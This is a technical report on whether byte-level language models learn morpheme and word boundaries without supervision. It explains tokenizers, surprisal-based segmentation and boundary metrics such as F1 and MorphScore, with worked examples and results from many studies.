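# Do language models learn linguistic boundaries without supervision? Learned segmentation and what it shows about internal representations

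## Linguistic units, byte-level models and what counts as unsupervised

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting what comes next. Its designers have to decide what each step of that prediction covers, such as a letter, part of a word or a whole word. Most current models use a tokenizer, a separate program that cuts text into pieces by rules that stay the same throughout training. A smaller family of models reads raw bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, and learns during training where to divide them into longer chunks. These chunks often look like words, or like stems and endings, and researchers often say that this resemblance emerged without supervision. Judging that claim requires knowing what the linguistic units are and how the models work, and critically examining what the researchers put in.

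### Morphemes, words, phrases and sentences

UTF-8, the standard encoding, stores each English letter, space or full stop as one byte, so the sentence "The farmers kept reaping until dark." is 36 bytes long. A Tamil or Hindi letter takes three bytes.

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function. "Farmers" has three: "farm", "-er" for the person who does it, and "-s" for more than one. "Kept" means "keep" plus past tense, but splitting it into "kep" and "t" leaves a stem that no longer looks like "keep". In *Unsupervised Learning of Morphology*, a survey of programs that learn word structure from raw text, Hammarström and Borin (2011) point out that such changes often accompany prefixes and suffixes and blur the boundaries between morphemes. Even an expert linguist therefore cannot always say exactly where one morpheme ends and the next begins.

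Words are hard to define across languages, even though English writing puts spaces between them. Haspelmath (2011), in *The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax*, examined ten criteria, including possible pauses and the ability to occur alone, and concluded that no good criteria exist for a word concept that holds in every language. Haspelmath's later definition, in Grammaticon's *Concept: word*, matches how linguists use the term, but it is a list of alternatives (a form that can stand alone, or a clitic, or a root or compound with its affixes), and the entry comments that "word" can hardly be a basic concept of grammar. The odd case in that list is the clitic, which Hammarström and Borin illustrate with "The girl I met yesterday's purse", where the "'s" belongs to the whole phrase "The girl I met yesterday" but is written as part of "yesterday's". Most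 work on learned boundaries avoids these problems by treating a word as whatever stands between two spaces, although Chinese is written without spaces between words.

A phrase is a group of words that behaves as one unit in the grammar. For example, "they" can replace "the farmers", and "then" can replace "until dark". Phrases can nest, as "until dark" does inside "kept reaping until dark", and dividing text into consecutive segments cannot represent this nesting. The sentence is the largest of the four units, and in English it usually ends with a full stop.

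The units share boundaries. If "kept" counts as one morpheme, the example has nine morphemes and eight boundaries between them, five of which are at spaces. A program that cut only at spaces would therefore find most of the morpheme boundaries in the sentence without using any information about the inside of words.

### Surprisal, entropy and bits per byte

A model that predicts text byte by byte gives, at each position, a probability to every byte that could come next. Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the byte that did come. A byte with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/32 has 5 bits. Here are invented but plausible figures for a model that has just read "The " and goes on to read "farmers":

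| Next byte | f | a | r | m | e | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | nearly 1 | 1/4 |
| Surprisal (bits) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The total is 14 bits over 7 bytes, or 2 bits per byte. Lower is better.

Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible next bytes, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If, after "The farm", the model gives 1/2 to "e", 1/4 to a space, 1/8 to "h" (for "farmhouse") and 1/8 to "s", the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If the next byte is then "e", its surprisal is only 1 bit. The difference matters when a model is generating text, because it can compute the entropy before it produces the next byte but the surprisal only afterwards.

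Bits per byte also lets us compare byte-level models with models that read larger pieces of text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) writes it as tokens per byte times average bits per token. If another model reads "farmers" as "farm" and "ers" and averages 7 bits per token, it uses 2 tokens for 7 bytes and scores 2/7 × 7 = 2 bits per byte. This is the same score as the byte-level model's, although 7 bits per token looks far worse than 2 bits per byte.

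Schaeffer and Koyejo use untrained models to show a flaw in bits per byte. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 256 bytes always scores 8 bits per byte, but the score of an untrained model with a tokenizer depends on its vocabulary size, and is best near 24,000 pieces on English web text. Byte-level models can therefore be compared fairly with each other, but a tokenized model has an advantage over them that does not come from learning. A low score also does not guarantee a useful model. Across 85 tokenizers attached to the same 24-layer network, the strongest correlation they found between bits per byte and a benchmark score was −0.30.

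### Dividing text before training

The usual tokenizer is byte-pair encoding. It starts with individual bytes as its vocabulary, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For example, it might join "i" and "n" early, then "in" and "g" to make "ing". It then applies the same merges to split every text. The merges depend only on frequency, so a piece that matches a morpheme does so because the morpheme is common.

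In practice, people add rules to tokenizers by hand. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Google's Gemma tokenizers, which split numbers into digits and preserve whitespace. Such rules can fail on languages they weren't designed for. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents a Tamil language model, describes one case in the tokenizer of Qwen2, a Chinese model family. Before merging, this tokenizer splits text into runs of letters. Unicode classes Tamil vowel signs as combining marks, not letters, so the rule breaks Tamil words at every vowel sign. Qwen2.5 uses 9.4 tokens per Tamil word on the project's samples. Agaram's developers suspect the rule is one reason, though they did not measure how much it contributes.

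A tokenizer also needs to look ahead. Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling*, observe that a tokenizer may split "civil aviatio" one way and then split the same letters differently once the "n" is added. This is an obstacle for a model that has to place boundaries while writing one character at a time, though not when the whole text is available.

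### Dividing text during training

Byte-level models that learn their own chunks mostly share one layout. The names of the parts here largely follow Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, and the order of the steps follows Dauncey and Wattenhofer:

1. A small encoder reads the bytes in order and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the bytes before it.
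2. A boundary detector turns each vector into a score between 0 and 1, and the score determines, by a threshold or a weighted coin toss, whether a new chunk starts there.
3. The model shortens the sequence to one vector per chunk, either by keeping only the vectors at the boundaries or by averaging within each chunk.
4. The backbone, which holds most of the layers, processes the short sequence.
5. The model copies each backbone output back over a stretch of bytes and adds the encoder's own vector for each byte.
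6. A small decoder predicts the next byte at every position.

This arrangement is meant to reduce computation. Dauncey and Wattenhofer's 147-million-parameter model has four encoder layers, twelve backbone layers and four decoder layers. With a boundary at one byte in five, the backbone layers would run about seven times on the 36-byte example sentence.

Two details of the layout affect what we can conclude from the chunks. First, the detector uses only the bytes so far. At the "m" of "The farm", the next bytes could be "ers", "house" or a space, so the detector cannot use the rest of the sentence to place boundaries, as a linguist can. Second, the addition in step 5 passes the encoder's vectors directly to the decoder. The single vector that represents a chunk in the backbone therefore need not contain everything about that chunk, because spelling information can reach the decoder without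 it.

Neitemeier and colleagues distinguish models with this kind of trained detector from models that cut text into blocks of equal size and models that take boundaries from an outside source, such as spaces or the entropy of another model. Learning where to cut is harder than any of these alternatives because a cut is either present or absent. A small change to a parameter usually leaves every cut in place, so ordinary gradient training gets no signal about how to improve them.

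### Grades of help

Hammarström and Borin define the unsupervised learning of word structure as learning from raw text with "as little supervision" as possible, and they count parameters, thresholds, human intervention and the choice of a model during development as supervision. Supervision is therefore a matter of degree. It ranges from providing linguists' own analyses to providing almost no help, and researchers use the phrase "without supervision" for several different amounts of help.

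Gold labels, the answers linguists provide, are the most direct help a model can get. A model trained on them doesn't count as unsupervised, but researchers can also use labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shi, Livescu and Gimpel, 2020) measured how much this helps models that infer phrase structure. ON-LSTM scored 39.0 out of 100 for agreement with linguists' phrase trees when researchers made every choice using the model's own prediction loss, and 51.5 when they used 15 labelled sentences instead. The Compound PCFG scored 39.2 either way. Related labels can help too. *The Right Byte First* (2026) cites a byte-level model whose training includes part-of-speech tags to steer its boundaries towards words.

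A rule-based analyser also supplies a linguist's knowledge. *Preserving Morphemes* (2026) describes a tokenizer for Nepali that divides words according to the language's grammar. Training a detector to imitate an existing tokenizer is a milder version of this, since the tokenizer contains hand-made rules. Nawrot and colleagues trained one variant of their model this way.

Spaces and punctuation in the input help a model find linguistic boundaries, though this help is easy to overlook. Dauncey and Wattenhofer report that their model learns to place boundaries at whitespace despite having no built-in bias towards linguistic structure. That is true of the design, but written English already marks most word boundaries with a space, which is a single byte value, so a detector can find them by recognising that byte.

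A word list or a cap on piece length narrows the ways a model can divide text. In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) write that tokenizer-free models avoid "any statistical or heuristic priors". Yet their segmental language models receive a list of the 10,000 most frequent words and cannot form a piece longer than five characters. These models compute the probability of a text by summing over all permitted ways of dividing it. Under the cap, "reaping" must be split, and only four two-piece divisions are possible, so a random choice among them would produce "reap" and "ing" one time in four. The cap can also force mistakes. The models in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) have the same limit, so they must split "little" and "kitchen", though neither word has a morpheme boundary inside it.

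Nearly every model with a trained detector also needs a compression target, a penalty in training that pushes the average chunk length towards a chosen value. Dauncey and Wattenhofer found that without it their model puts a boundary at every byte, which predicts best but uses the most computation. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, say that their model H-Net learns meaningful chunks "without any heuristics or explicit supervision", but they too add a penalty on the ratio of bytes to chunks, because training may otherwise keep nearly everything or discard too much. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) uses a looser target, with only an upper and a lower bound. Other targets include knowledge of the language. Nawrot and colleagues set the expected share of boundaries to 0.2 for English, Hebrew and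 Vietnamese but 0.37 for Finnish. A target can come close to giving a model the number of words, though not their positions, since one boundary per six bytes is exactly the rate of words in the example sentence.

The purest case is a model that learns from prediction loss alone, with none of these aids, and it is rare. The closest example is in *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a plain byte-level network with no boundary detector and had it copy short strings of English words. In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier positions) concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, even when the strings contained no spaces. However, the spaces were missing only from the test strings, and a model trained on ordinary text has seen the same words between spaces many times. The network also received extra features for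 short runs of bytes, and for the first 30% of training it worked on averages of four bytes at a time. These aids contain no linguistic information, but they favour grouping nearby bytes.

### Three separate claims

The simplest claim about learned boundaries is that they coincide with the edges of linguistic units. Researchers can test this by comparing them with gold boundaries, using a measure such as boundary F1, which rewards a model for finding the gold boundaries and penalises it for adding others. A high score shows that the boundaries coincide but not why, since spaces, a length cap or a well-chosen compression target could each have produced the match.

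A stronger claim is that the boundaries fall where they do because dividing text into morphemes or words makes the next byte easier to predict. A match between learned and linguistic boundaries is weak evidence for this. A better test moves the boundaries, keeps their number the same and checks whether prediction gets worse. The Nepali experiments in *Preserving Morphemes* come fairly close to that test, and their results are mixed. Compared with plain byte-pair encoding, grammar-guided pieces lowered bits per byte by 0.9 to 1.6% in models of 17 million parameters. But pieces from Morfessor, a program that finds morpheme-like units from statistics without labels, produced the same gain while matching the human boundaries less accurately. Something about morpheme-like pieces therefore helped prediction a little, but matching the human boundaries more accurately didn't improve it further.

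The strongest claim is that the model represents the units internally, meaning that its vectors contain a state that stands for "farm" or "-ing" and that later computation uses. Whether a model marks boundaries is poor evidence for or against this. A detector that reacts to the space byte marks words well without representing any of them. The plain network of Wang and colleagues marks no boundaries, but it still collects information near the ends of words.

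## Measuring agreement between learned boundaries and linguistic units

Comparing a model's boundaries with gold boundaries involves choices that can move the score from near zero to near one, even when the model stays the same.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are gold, and recall is the share of gold boundaries that the model predicted. One of the words Vemula and Krishnamurthy followed through training is "reaping", with the gold division reap|ing. At one stage their segmental language model divided it as re|ap|ing. One of these two boundaries is gold, so precision is 1/2. The only gold boundary is among the predictions, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

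F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/2 × 1 / (1/2 + 1) = 0.67

F1 also equals twice the number of hits divided by the total number of predicted and gold boundaries, here 2 × 1 / (2 + 1). Swapping the predicted and gold boundaries therefore doesn't change F1, so it can also be used to compare two models. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) uses 1 − F1 as a distance for this purpose. By that measure, Bolmo, a byte-level model converted from a tokenized one, puts its boundaries in almost the same places as the original tokenizer.

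Unit F1 is stricter than boundary F1 because it counts a morpheme, word or phrase as correct only if the model finds both of its edges and puts no boundary between them. Of the three units in re|ap|ing, only "ing" is correct, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 falls to 0.4. The gap between the two measures can be much wider. *H+ Embedding* (2026), which groups the words of search queries into multi-word terms, includes a baseline that keeps every word separate. Against one annotator's 200 segmentations, this baseline scored 0.81 on boundary F1 and zero on multi-word terms, since it cannot produce any.

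The F1 score also depends on the averaging method. Suppose a model divides "reaping" correctly but leaves the Turkish word "kitaplarımızda" ("in our books", gold kitap|lar|ımız|da) whole. The words score 1 and 0, so the macro F1, which averages over words, is 0.5. The micro F1, which pools all the boundaries first, is 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4, because the Turkish word has three of the four gold boundaries.

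Scores also depend on whether the end of a word counts as a boundary. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026), the source of the Turkish example, lists that word's gold boundaries as positions 5, 8, 12 and 14. Position 14 is the end of the word, which every segmentation gets right. If the end counts, re|ap|ing scores 0.8, and leaving "reaping" whole scores 0.67 instead of 0.

### What guessing scores

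Let r be the share of positions that are gold boundaries, and suppose a program ignores the text and marks positions at random at a rate q. A text of N positions has rN gold boundaries and qN predictions, and on average rqN of them coincide. Precision is then rqN/qN = r and recall is rqN/rN = q, so

F1 = 2rq / (r + q)

If a fraction r of positions are true boundaries and a guesser marks each position at random with probability q, its expected precision is r and its expected recall is q, which gives an F1 score of about 2rq / (r + q). This score rises with q, so the guesser does best by marking every position, which scores 2r / (1 + r). With one word boundary per six bytes, roughly the rate in English, guessing at the correct rate scores 0.17 and marking every byte scores 0.29. A detector that scores 0.8 on such text is clearly doing better than guessing.

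Where boundaries are dense, the same score can be worthless. Zhou and Anderson (2026), in *What Transfers Across Cuneiform?*, tested ways of finding words in cuneiform, the script of ancient Mesopotamia. One method cuts wherever the next sign is improbable given the current one (its transitional probability). The other is Morfessor, the program that finds morpheme-like units from statistics. Both took their statistics from texts that already had word divisions. These are the boundary F1 scores on two sets of documents, with 50,000 training words for the Akkadian set:

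| Method | Akkadian | Old Babylonian |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at every position | 0.961 | 0.540 |
| Transitional probability | 0.968 | 0.567 |
| Morfessor | 0.991 | 0.551 |

By the formula, a baseline of 0.961 means about 92% of the positions in the Akkadian documents were word boundaries. Transitional probability closes 18% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, while Morfessor closes 77%. On the Old Babylonian documents, neither method does much better than marking every position as a boundary.

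Zhou and Anderson also report beating an earlier dictionary-based system, which scored 0.74, by more than 23 points. However, the earlier system's score comes from Middle Babylonian texts. A score of 0.74 would be far below the guessing level on the Akkadian documents and far above it on the Old Babylonian ones. Without a guessing baseline for the Middle Babylonian texts, we can't tell whether the gap comes from the methods or from how often boundaries occur in the texts.

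### The circular-shift test

The formula gives a guesser's average score but not how far a lucky guesser might stray from it. It also describes marks scattered at random, whereas learned boundaries tend to have some regular spacing. Neitemeier and colleagues use a control that keeps the spacing. They slide the model's whole pattern of boundaries along the text, wrap whatever falls off the end round to the beginning, and compute the score again. Many such shifts produce a range of scores for patterns with the same number of boundaries and the same gaps. The result is a Z-score:

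Z = (actual score − mean of shifted scores) / standard deviation of shifted scores

They apply the test to boundary enrichment, which measures whether chunks start at bytes that are hard to predict, but it works equally well for F1. For example, suppose a detector marks the start of all five words after the first in "The farmers kept reaping until dark." Over the 36 possible shifts, each of its five marks lands once on each of the five gold positions, which makes 25 hits, or an average of 0.69 per shift. The mean F1 is therefore 0.14, the same chance level that the guessing formula gives, but the shifts also show how much F1 varies around that mean.

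A high Z shows that a match is not due to chance, but the match may still be weak, because Z grows with the amount of text. Every learned detector that Neitemeier and colleagues tested had a Z above 30, including one whose chunks started at bytes only 19% harder to predict than average. In mixed data, a large shift can also move boundaries from program code into prose, so part of a high Z may come from having the right density of boundaries in each region.

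The test doesn't rule out simple explanations either, because a rule that marks every space would pass it easily. Researchers have to compare a detector with that rule to show that the detector does more than find spaces.

### MorphScore

MorphScore is the score this report mentions most often for boundaries inside words. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) introduced it to test tokenizers in 22 languages. Half are agglutinative languages like Turkish, which tends to add a separate suffix for each grammatical feature, and half are fusional languages like Greek, where one ending often expresses several features.

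Each test word has one marked boundary, which is the leftmost one for Korean words that had several. A tokenizer gets 1 for a word if it cuts at the marked boundary and 0 if it doesn't, whatever other cuts it makes. Words the tokenizer leaves whole are excluded, and the score for a language is the average over the rest.

MorphScore measures recall but not precision, so splitting a word between every pair of letters gets the maximum score. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, give the example g|a|t|h|e|r|e|d, which has a MorphScore of 1 but a boundary F1 of 0.25. Their Turkish example is "arabaları" ("cars", as the object of a verb), with the gold division araba|lar|ı. The division araba|ları scores 1 and arabalar|ı scores 0, although each finds one of the two boundaries.

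Tokenizers find some kinds of boundary more reliably than others. On words of three or more morphemes, Poelman and colleagues found that a German tokenizer hit 89% of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 18% of the others. The figures were 86% and 45% in English, but the order reversed in Spanish, at 38% and 48%. A tokenizer's score on one kind of boundary therefore doesn't show how well it finds the others.

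Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, fixed part of this problem. The new version reports precision as well as recall and derives the gold boundaries automatically. It compares each word with its dictionary form and treats the longest stretch they share as the stem, so comparing "launched" with "launch" gives launch|ed. It counts anything before the stem as one prefix and anything after it as one suffix. They built datasets for 86 languages and kept the 70 that had at least 100 words.

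The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 had the best recall of the five tested, at 0.56, but its precision was 0.13, so about seven in eight of its cuts were in the wrong place.

By default, the new version gives frequent words more weight and still leaves out words that the tokenizer keeps whole. If a user includes those words, they count as correct, which generally raises the score. Arnett and colleagues chose these defaults because the resulting scores predicted benchmark results slightly better than scores from the alternatives, not on linguistic grounds. But the relationship was negative, and the scores explained at most about 2% of the variation in those results.

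MorphScore penalizes some correct boundaries because it treats everything after the stem as one suffix. Its gold division of "kitaplarımızda" is kitap|larımızda, so a model that divided the word as a linguist would, kitap|lar|ımız|da, would get a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of Irish tokenization, includes this lack of detail among its criticisms of MorphScore.

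The test also leaves out words with a single morpheme, so a model can split "kitchen" into "kit" and "chen" without lowering its score. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) excludes both these words and unsplit words, which leaves about 2,000 Telugu word forms to score.

Some languages are missing. Arabic forms many words by changing the vowels inside a root, as in "kataba" ("he wrote") and "kātib" ("writer"), so no cut separates the morphemes. Vietnamese and Chinese are missing because they have too few prefixes and suffixes. The datasets also differ in size. Vemula and Krishnamurthy list 30,076 words for Turkish but only 131 for Malayalam. With 131 words, a hit rate near one half is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

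### Boundaries that miss by one

In "kept reaping", a model can mark the word boundary at the "t", the space or the "r". Marking the space makes sense for a model that predicts the next byte, because the backbone then runs after the model reads the space and before it predicts "r". Neitemeier and colleagues accordingly judge a boundary at one byte by how hard the next byte is to predict.

If the gold standard puts each boundary at the first letter of a word, a detector that marks all five spaces in the example sentence gets no hits and an F1 of 0. The evaluator can raise F1 to 1 by moving every mark one byte to the right.

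Hwang and colleagues report that H-Net with one level of chunking tends to put boundaries at spaces and similar bytes, and that the first level of their two-level version also puts them after the first few characters of each word. MorphScore evaluates only boundaries inside words, so it ignores those at spaces and counts one near the start of a word, as in r|eaping, as an error. This is why Vemula and Krishnamurthy can give H-Net scores below 0.1 in every language and also mention in a footnote that it mostly divides text at whitespace. The low scores are evidence that H-Net misses morphemes, but they don't measure whether it finds words.

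Spaces also affect where a word ends, because many tokenizers attach each space to the word after it. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "good" into " go" and "od". The same two pieces occur in "good movie" and in "goodness", so one can tell whether the word is complete only by checking if the next piece begins with a space. In scripts where a letter takes several bytes, such as Tamil, a boundary that is off by one byte can fall inside a letter, where no gold boundary exists.

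The safest way to handle misaligned boundaries is to score them at a few fixed offsets and report every result, because shifting all the boundaries together doesn't change the chance level. A tolerance window, which counts every prediction within a set distance of a gold boundary as correct, is riskier. *When F1 Fails* (2025) uses one to score the division of conversations into topics, which is reasonable because topic changes are rare. But for byte-level boundaries in English, a tolerance of one byte on either side would cover half of all positions, and the F1 from marking every byte would rise from 0.29 to 0.67.

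### Disputed gold boundaries

Haspelmath's conclusion that no definition of a word holds across languages applies to every word-level score. Researchers who use spaces as the gold standard are measuring agreement with a spelling convention. One way to respond to this problem is to make a weaker claim. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, compared how many bits different units need to encode the speech sounds of English audiobooks, and found that words needed the fewest. Kamper claims only that the most efficient unit is larger than a syllable and smaller than a long phrase, which doesn't depend on how linguists define a word.

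The gold standard for morphemes can be surface or canonical segmentation. Surface segmentation cuts the word as written, so "funniest" becomes funn|i|est. Canonical segmentation restores the standard form of each morpheme and gives fun|y|est. A model that only places boundaries in text cannot produce the "y". *The SIGMORPHON 2022 Shared Task on Morpheme Segmentation* (Batsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) reports a competition on canonical segmentation in nine languages. Morfessor, which only places boundaries, scored 37.65 out of 100 in English, against 93.63 for the best system trained on labelled words. Some of that gap is due to the format of the answers. The Czech data, however, used surface segmentation, because Czech morphemes vary so much in form that the annotators had not managed to group the variants.

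Researchers who need surface boundaries often exclude words whose gold morphemes don't join up to give the written word. *DUET* (2026), a study of segmentation for languages with little data, does this, and MorphScore does much the same. Excluding these words makes the scoring fair, but the results describe only the regular part of the vocabulary.

Compounds cause a different problem, because the gold division can omit the boundary between their parts. MorphScore divides "meadowlarks" into meadowlark|s. The segmental language model of Vemula and Krishnamurthy segmented it as mea|dow|lark|s, which scores 0.5, although the cut between "dow" and "lark" correctly separates "meadow" from "lark". If the gold division were meadow|lark|s, the same output would score 0.8.

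The correct way to divide a word can also depend on the sentence. Batsuren and colleagues cite the Mongolian word "эмээ", which is one morpheme when it means "grandmother" and two when it means "one's medicine". A word list can hold only one of these divisions, but a byte-level model reads the preceding text and could in principle use it to choose between them. A fair test therefore has to present words in sentences.

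Human annotators often disagree as well. When two people marked multi-word terms for *H+ Embedding*, the boundary F1 between them was 0.436, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.166. The study's learned segmenter scored about 0.90 against one of these annotators, so that score partly reflects that person's habits.

Stephen and Libovický's *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* evaluates segmentation without gold boundaries. It measures how consistently pieces of words go with grammatical features such as plural or past tense, which annotators have recorded for far more languages than gold boundaries. The paper reports that the results correlate well with traditional boundary scores.

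### What selected examples can establish

Papers on learned boundaries often print a few lines of text with the chunks in colour. Such examples can disprove a general claim. Hwang and colleagues show H-Net joining "the backbone" and "such as" into single chunks, so it does not simply cut at every space. Readers can also see which byte a detector marks, which they need to know when choosing a scoring convention.

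Readers cannot tell from selected examples how often good divisions occur, because whoever chose the examples had many to choose from. Vemula and Krishnamurthy print a score beside each word in their tables, which allows a rough check. Late in training, the six English words they display average about 0.72, while the full English test set levels off near 0.5. One of the six is "reaping", which the model ends up dividing perfectly.

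## Why prediction difficulty marks word boundaries

The next letter of a text is usually hardest to predict at the start of a word and gets easier to predict as the word goes on. For example, many English words begin with "fa", but only a few begin with "farme". When the word ends, any word that fits the sentence can follow, so the next letter becomes harder to predict again. A program that marks these increases in difficulty can find many word boundaries without a word list, even in text without spaces.

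### Two rules on one string

Suppose a model has read "the" in a text without spaces and goes on to read "farmerskept". These illustrative figures reuse the earlier ones for "farmers":

| Next letter | f | a | r | m | e | r | s | k | e | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | nearly 1 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Surprisal (bits) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

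A threshold rule starts a new chunk at every letter whose surprisal is above a fixed value. With a threshold of 4 bits, it correctly divides the string into farmers|kept. At 2.5 bits, it produces f|armers|k|ept, because the second letter of a word is still fairly hard to predict.

A rise rule starts a new chunk wherever surprisal is higher than it was at the previous letter, which gives farmer|s|kept. It doesn't cut before the "a", where surprisal falls from 5 bits to 3, but it does cut before the "s", where surprisal rises from 0 bits to 2. A threshold rule can find this suffix only if the threshold is below 2 bits, and then it also splits the stems, giving f|a|rmer|s|k|e|pt. If the rise rule ignores increases of 2 bits or less, it gives farmers|kept again. Changing one number can therefore turn a rule that finds some morphemes into one that finds words.

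The suffix "-s" is hard to predict for much the same reason as a new word. After "thefarmer", the word might continue with "s", or it might be over, in which case the next letter could begin almost any verb. Neither rule finds the boundary between "farm" and "-er", because in this example the "e" is no harder for the model to predict than the "m" before it.

Both rules also work with entropy, and the choice of measure makes little difference in practice. *ByteSpan* (Goriely, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) built tokenizer vocabularies with each measure, and the two sets overlapped by 86 to 99%.

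### Successor counts, Elman's network and the infant experiments

The linguist Zellig Harris turned this regularity into a procedure in *From Phoneme to Morpheme* (1955). Harris counted how many different phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) could follow the first phoneme of an utterance, then the first two, and so on. He placed boundaries where this successor count peaked.

We can do the same with letters in a tiny Swahili vocabulary that *DUET* gives as an illustration. It has 14 words. Twelve combine a prefix (ni-, u- or a-), a tense marker (-na- or -li-) and a stem (soma or pika), and the other two are "sana" ("very") and "nini" ("what"). These are the counts for "ninasoma" ("I am reading"), which has the gold division ni|na|soma:

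| Letters read so far | n | ni | nin | nina | ninas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible next letters | i | n, l | a, i | s, p | o |
| Successor count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1 | 0 |

The count is high at both gold boundaries, but it is equally high after "nin", where there is no boundary. This happens only because the unrelated word "nini" starts with the same three letters. Entropy, which accounts for how many words continue with each letter, is hardly better.

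Counting from the end of the word avoids the false boundary. The letter before "asoma" is always "n", so the backward entropy there is 0. It is 1.58 bits before "nasoma" and 1 bit before "soma". *DUET* uses both directions. A language model that reads from left to right has only the forward statistics, so it can produce false boundaries of this kind.

Jeffrey Elman replaced the counts with the prediction error of a neural network in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). He generated 200 short sentences from a 15-word vocabulary and joined them into a stream of 4,963 letters with no spaces. He then trained a small recurrent network to predict the next letter from the current one and a summary it carried forward of the earlier letters. Its error tended to be high at the first letter of a word and to fall through the rest of the word. However, this task was much easier than predicting real text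 because the stream contained only 15 different words.

Infants are also sensitive to this kind of statistic. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented words, such as "golatu" and "daropi", in random order without pauses. Within a word, each syllable determined the next, so the next syllable's surprisal was 0 bits. Any of the other three words could follow a word, so the surprisal of the next word's first syllable was 1.58 bits.

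The researchers then played the infants some of these words and "part-words" such as "tudaro", which joins the end of "golatu" to the start of "daropi". The infants listened to the words for 6.8 seconds on average and to the part-words for 7.6 seconds, which suggests that the part-words sounded less familiar. However, the part-words had occurred about a third as often as the words, so the infants could have been responding to frequency instead. The same researchers removed this difference in a 1998 experiment, and infants still distinguished the words from the part-words.

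### Language models trained without spaces

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, tested the idea on a larger scale, using real text. They deleted every space, but not the punctuation, from Wikipedia text in English (2.3 billion words), German and Italian, and trained recurrent networks to predict the next character. The LSTMs, recurrent networks that can hold information over longer stretches, performed better than the others.

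Instead of cutting the text where surprisal was high, they looked inside each network for a single hidden unit whose activity tracked the ends of words. The best LSTM units had correlations with word ends of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. Hahn and Baroni then used a small labelled sample to set a cut-off on the unit's activity, and compared the result with a classifier that could use the whole hidden layer:

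| LSTM test | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary F1 on running text, one unit | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.856 |
| Boundary F1 on running text, whole layer | 0.930 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| Accuracy on new words, one unit | 0.775 | 0.808 | 0.755 |
| Accuracy on new words, whole layer | 0.900 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

If words average five letters, marking every position would give an F1 of 0.33, so these scores are far above guessing. The labels helped the researchers find and read the unit, but the network learned only by predicting characters. Tracking word ends helps it do this, because the likely next letters change there. The accuracy test is stricter than the F1 test because none of its words appear in the classifier's training sample. The accuracy test has equal numbers of word-final and other positions, so Hahn and Baroni took 0.5 as chance.

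That chance level is probably too low. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) ran the same kind of balanced test on untrained networks, and accuracy ranged from 51% in French to 68% in Italian. In their data, 84% of Italian words end in one of four vowels, so a classifier can do fairly well just by recognising the current sound.

In their main experiment, Goriely and Buttery trained small GPT-2-type models on transcripts of speech around children in 31 languages. They converted the transcripts to phonemes and removed the word boundaries, but kept the boundaries between utterances. The smallest models had 400,000 parameters and about 20,000 words of training data, and the largest, for English only, had 19 million parameters and about 5 million words.

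They tried four cues for placing boundaries:

- the entropy of the next phoneme
- its surprisal
- its rank in the model's list of predictions
- the probability that the utterance is about to end

Goriely and Buttery combined each cue with a threshold rule, a rise rule that requires a minimum increase, and a peak rule that marks a position if the cue is higher there than at both its neighbours. The peak rule needs no tuning, but it cannot mark two positions in a row, so it can't find the boundaries on both sides of "I" in "can I help you". In their example, it misses the start of "help". It also ignores the size of a peak, so a tiny peak makes it mark a boundary inside "fingers".

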